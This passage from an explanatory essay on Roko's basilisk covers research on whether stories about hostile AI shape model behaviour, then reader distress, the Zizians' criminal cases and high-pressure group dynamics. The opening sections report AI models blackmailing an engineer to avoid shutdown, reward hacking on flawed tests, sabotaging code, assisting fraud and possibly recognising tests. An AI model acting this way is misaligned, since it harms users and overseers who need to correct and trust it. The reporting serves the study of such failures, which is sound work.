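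OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging follow-up from March 2026. The researchers trained one copy of a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones. A third copy got neither. All three then learned to reason through math and coding problems, without any safety training. On questions like those in the earlier study, the three copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies usually did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score.

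The researchers suggested that both kinds of document may have helped by making the model more aware of alignment problems. They also warned that the documents might only have made it better at recognizing tests.

### Stories about blackmail

The worry reached the news in May 2026, when Anthropic offered an explanation for one of its best-known test results. In the test's fictional scenario, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a statement quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. Euronews's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s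 blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) also reports that Anthropic thought fictional stories online were the reason.

The evidence for this is indirect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that a model behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. They inferred that it was falling back on older expectations about AIs, "most likely" learned from science fiction, but they didn't test this by removing science fiction from the training data. They also said that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so it had not prepared the model to act as an agent. The company's training therefore failed to remove the idea of blackmail, even if the model got that idea from fiction.

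Their results with better text were stronger. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also helped. Training on examples in which the model resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, but examples that also discussed its values reduced it to 3%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later training, unlike in OpenAI's experiment, possibly because Anthropic's documents set out principles and reasons, or because its later training was aimed at preventing harm. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which principles their earlier training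 documents described.

Better text doesn't prevent all misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to keep a model that learns to cheat from misbehaving more widely, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers trained the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating, and the documents did not protect it. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in Anthropic's test, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

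Together, these experiments support adding good examples much more than they support avoiding discussion. None of them tested whether stories about the basilisk make a model more vindictive. Even where removing text helped, developers could filter it from their training data while everyone else continued to read and argue about it. Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out some subjects, such as detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help the model work out when someone is watching, but the people who design the monitoring still need to be able to read them.

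## Distress, loyalty and high-pressure groups

Stories about hostile AI can affect the people who read them as well as the models trained on them. Yudkowsky justified deleting Roko's post partly by saying that it had psychologically harmed some readers, while Gwern wrote that only a few members of LessWrong took it very seriously. Both could be right, and neither gave a count. Gwern also found it funny how many people seemed to know exactly whom the basilisk affected without knowing any such person.

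### How many people the basilisk has frightened

The documented cases of distress are few, and some are second-hand. They include Roko, a colleague of his who had nightmares, and an unknown number of readers who wrote to RationalWiki for help. A LessWrong commenter described one badly upset reader, possibly Roko's colleague, as someone who felt emotions very strongly and was prone to anxiety and obsession.

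The closest thing to a prevalence figure is from the 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers. About 79% said they had never felt any anxiety about the basilisk, about 9% said they had, and the other 12% said they had only because they worry about everything. The question covered any anxiety at any time, so someone who felt uneasy for an evening counted the same as someone who couldn't sleep for months. Respondents chose to take part, and people badly hurt by the idea may have stopped visiting the site. There is no figure for the general public or for how many people needed treatment.

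### Advice to frightened readers

One LessWrong user wrote a post for readers who no longer believed that ignoring the basilisk would keep them safe. The user argued that because many people stay frightened despite the counterarguments, a future AI could expect its threat to work on some of them. But these people would be just as frightened if the real AI never punished anybody, so their fear gives it no reason to carry out the threat.

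Another user wanted proof that such blackmail was impossible, arguing that some torture would always be bad enough to outweigh everything else. A commenter replied that even extreme suffering matters only if it is likely enough. He thought anyone who wasn't a professional decision theorist had better things to spend their time on, including more concrete and urgent dangers from AI. For people who still wanted to investigate, he suggested writing a program that reasons its way into being blackmailed and then checking each step.

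Demanding absolute proof can keep a fear going. Clinicians see a similar pattern in obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which reassurance brings relief for a while, but the doubt returns and the person looks for more. A standard treatment teaches people to leave the doubt unanswered until it bothers them less. Nobody can diagnose a stranger from a forum post, but a reader who has gone through every objection to the basilisk several times and still can't stop probably needs help with anxiety more than another objection. For someone who has heard only the threat, the objections may be enough.

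RationalWiki's editors set out the weaknesses of the basilisk argument and told worried readers that others had worked through the same fear and calmed down. They also warned that people who spend a lot of time on LessWrong can pick up odd habits of thought without the usual social checks.

### Anxiety about AI in general

Fear of the basilisk is a small part of a wider anxiety about AI. Beth Singler, the anthropologist who studied the basilisk as implicit religion, described that anxiety in *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (*Zygon*, 2019). She did fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists and groups interested in superintelligence, and found both hope and despair about the future they expected. Ethnography can show what such feelings are like, but not how common they are. Singler did her research before ChatGPT, when far fewer people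 had reason to think about superintelligence.

Surveys of the public have mostly measured concern, which is much milder than distress. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 50% of 5,023 US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 10% were more excited than concerned. Someone who worries about her job or fake videos counts as concerned, even if she has never thought about extinction.

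Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) asked more directly about dread in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence*, a questionnaire study of 300 people in Saudi Arabia. They reported that 96% of participants had a fear of death connected with AI. With a rate that high, the questionnaire probably measured agreement with worrying statements, and it can't be used to identify the people who need help.

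There is less evidence about people who work on AI. Anthropic's 2026 survey of its staff covers what they expect AI to achieve, but not how they feel about it. Reporters have linked mental health crises among several rationalists (members of the community around LessWrong) to the stress of feeling responsible for humanity's survival. Nobody knows how many others felt the same responsibility and stayed well, so these cases don't show how large the risk is.

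A milder fear appears in how some people talk to chatbots. In a late 2024 survey by TechRadar's publisher, 67% of American users said they were polite to AI. Most of them thought it was the right thing to do, but 12% of all users said they were polite in case of a robot uprising. Some of that 12% were surely joking, as the musician Grimes was when she promised that listening to one of her songs would make future AI overlords less likely to delete a listener's offspring.

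Politeness takes almost no effort, so someone may say "please" to a chatbot as insurance against punishment by a future AI, even if she doesn't believe in that danger. Her reasoning avoids one weakness of Roko's argument, because a company may really keep a record of what she typed. But as in Roko's argument, a future AI would gain nothing by punishing her for rudeness after the fact.

### The Zizians

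Since 2025, news coverage of the Zizians, a group that investigators have linked to six violent deaths, has often mentioned the basilisk. Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for people around the blogger Ziz LaSota. The group formed around the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area, then fell out with its leaders and organisations. They accused those organisations of discriminating against transgender people and of ignoring animals in their plans for a friendly AI. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reports that members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI.

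Authorities describe LaSota as the group's leader. Her lawyers said in court filings that she rejects the term "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult, according to WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that LaSota had been preoccupied with Roko's Basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to expect "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" to torture her for as long as the universe lasted if she kept trying to save the world.

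This threat is the reverse of Roko's. His AI was benevolent and punished people who did too little to save the world, so a person who gave in to the threat would give more to the cause. LaSota feared that hostile AIs would punish her for trying to save the world, so giving in would mean abandoning the cause. Her threat is closer to the opposite basilisk, which tortures people who helped. The two started from similar ideas and reached contradictory conclusions about what an AI would demand, which is what one would expect if nobody can tell what such an AI would want.

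The quotation describes what LaSota once believed would happen to her. It doesn't show that anyone else in the group shared the fear, or that the fear led anyone to hurt another person. The reported evidence in the criminal cases is about guns, shell casings, text messages and a traffic stop.

### The criminal cases

Prosecutors in four states have brought charges against people linked to the group:

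- **Vermont:** Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, in a shootout after a traffic stop on 20 January 2025. Another agent killed her companion, Felix Bauckholt. She could face the death penalty. In September 2026 the judge held the first hearing in more than a year, said she would supervise the slow sharing of evidence, and set another hearing for 23 November, as Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*. Officials said they had stopped the car because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. Youngblut's lawyer says agents already knew that the visa was valid when they decided to detain the pair, according to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026).
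- **Pennsylvania:** In June 2026 prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, who died in a shooting at their home on New Year's Eve 2022. She has denied killing them. The district attorney said he had no "smoking gun" but a large body of evidence, including shell casings from her backyard in Vermont that matched those at the scene, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. He thinks that she did not act alone.
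- **California:** Two people are awaiting trial over a 2022 attack on their landlord, Curtis Lind, in which another member of the group died. Prosecutors charged a third person with killing Lind in January 2025, three days before the Vermont shooting, according to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*. The trial over the 2022 attack has a tentative date in January 2027, according to Ngo's *Zizian Death Cult Murder Trial Delayed Again*, whose author is openly hostile to the group.
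- **Maryland:** Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank in February 2025, and the state charged them with trespassing and with gun and drug offences. The state's case against LaSota stopped in August 2026, and Blank is out on bond, according to Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*. LaSota still faces a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive, to which she has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged her over any of the six deaths, as Moise (2026) notes in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*. She will represent herself, according to Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

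### How high stakes put pressure on a group

Insiders have tried to explain why the rationalist community produced groups like this. Anna Salamon directs the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. She told *The New York Times* that many people expect AI either to bring utopia or to kill everyone, and that this is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Her remark carries some weight because she was criticising her own community.

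In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk*, 2025), Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to the rationalist community, argues that Yudkowsky's early essays seemed to promise readers that if they learned to think better, they could join a small elite shaping the future of humanity. Most readers found the essays useful and got on with their lives. Some of those who took the promise literally looked for a group that would fulfil it. In the groups that went wrong, members spent enormous amounts of time analysing one another's minds and had little contact with outsiders who might have noticed a problem.

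A belief that time is short makes this worse. Someone who thinks humanity has two years left has a reason to work through weekends, skip a doctor's appointment or put off an argument with the group's leader until the crisis is over. Any one of these choices may be sensible, but the crisis has no agreed end, so she may never go to the doctor or have the argument.

Isolation makes a group harder to leave. If a woman's employer is also her landlord and all her friends work there too, she would lose her income, home and friends by quitting. Her loyalty is then weak evidence that she still agrees with the group.

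Members may also stop listening to outsiders. If they think nobody else understands the danger, they can dismiss any objection as ignorance. If they think their ideas are dangerous, they may forbid one another to discuss them outside the group, so nobody can get a second opinion. The basilisk is an extreme case, because a frightened person may believe that confiding in a friend would endanger the friend, and so hide the fear from the people most likely to help.

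High stakes can also make ordinary morality look trivial. Suppose a group believes that a fraud would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is worth

8 billion ÷ 1 million = 8,000 lives

The group admits that the fraud might backfire and raise the risk by the same amount. If its members are 51% sure it will help, they still expect to save

0.51 × 8,000 − 0.49 × 8,000 = 160 lives

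This apparent justification for robbing a few investors depends on a figure that nobody can estimate to within two percentage points. If the true figure is 49%, the fraud will cause a net loss of 160 lives on average. People who want to commit the fraud will also tend to overestimate how much it will help. A flat rule against fraud and violence prevents this mistake because it doesn't depend on the estimate.

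### People who hold the same beliefs without harm

Greg Epstein, who studies religion, goes further than Brennan. He told *The New York Times* that the rationalist movement as a whole is close to being a cult, given the billions at stake and its plan to transform lives across the world. But money and grand plans are common in politics and business. A better sign of a high-pressure group is how it treats people who disagree or leave. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it of gambling with people's lives, two colleagues backed him in public and kept their jobs. A cult would be unlikely to tolerate that, although this is only one case.

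Most people who fear superintelligence lead ordinary lives. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter about slowing AI down. In February, The Independent counted seven people with ties to the Zizians in jail. The signers' beliefs vary, and probably few share LaSota's, but many think AI could be catastrophic.

This comparison doesn't prove that the beliefs play no part. If expecting an AI catastrophe raised a person's chance of joining a violent group tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, we would still expect only 0.1 members among 10,000 believers, and nearly all believers would be harmless. A handful of cases can't show whether the belief raises the risk, especially since people who are already isolated or estranged from their families may be more drawn both to frightening ideas and to intense groups.

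### Protective habits

Brennan mainly advises people to keep the parts of their lives separate. Someone who works on AI risk should be able to leave her job without losing her home or her friends, and she should have some friends who don't share her beliefs. She should be wary of any group that offers to repair her mind, particularly if the offer comes from her boss. Employers can help by not acting as landlords or therapists to their staff, and by making clear that research secrecy doesn't stop staff from talking to a doctor or a friend about their fears.

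Salamon's point about all-or-nothing thinking also suggests the habit of spending some time thinking about the outcomes in between. AI might do serious damage that people survive, or progress might take decades longer than expected. Someone who has pictured being 60 in a world still without superintelligence is less likely to give up everything for the next two years.

If someone concludes that the stakes justify something she would normally think wrong, she should describe the plan to a person outside the group and wait for an answer before acting. If she is unwilling to describe it to anyone who might object, that is a reason to drop it.

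Nobody has tested these habits in a trial, but they take little effort and would make sense even if superintelligence were 50 years away. Telling a friend may be the most useful one for someone frightened by the basilisk. Hearing about it would not put the friend in any more danger, because a future AI would have no more to gain by punishing the friend than by punishing the person who told them.
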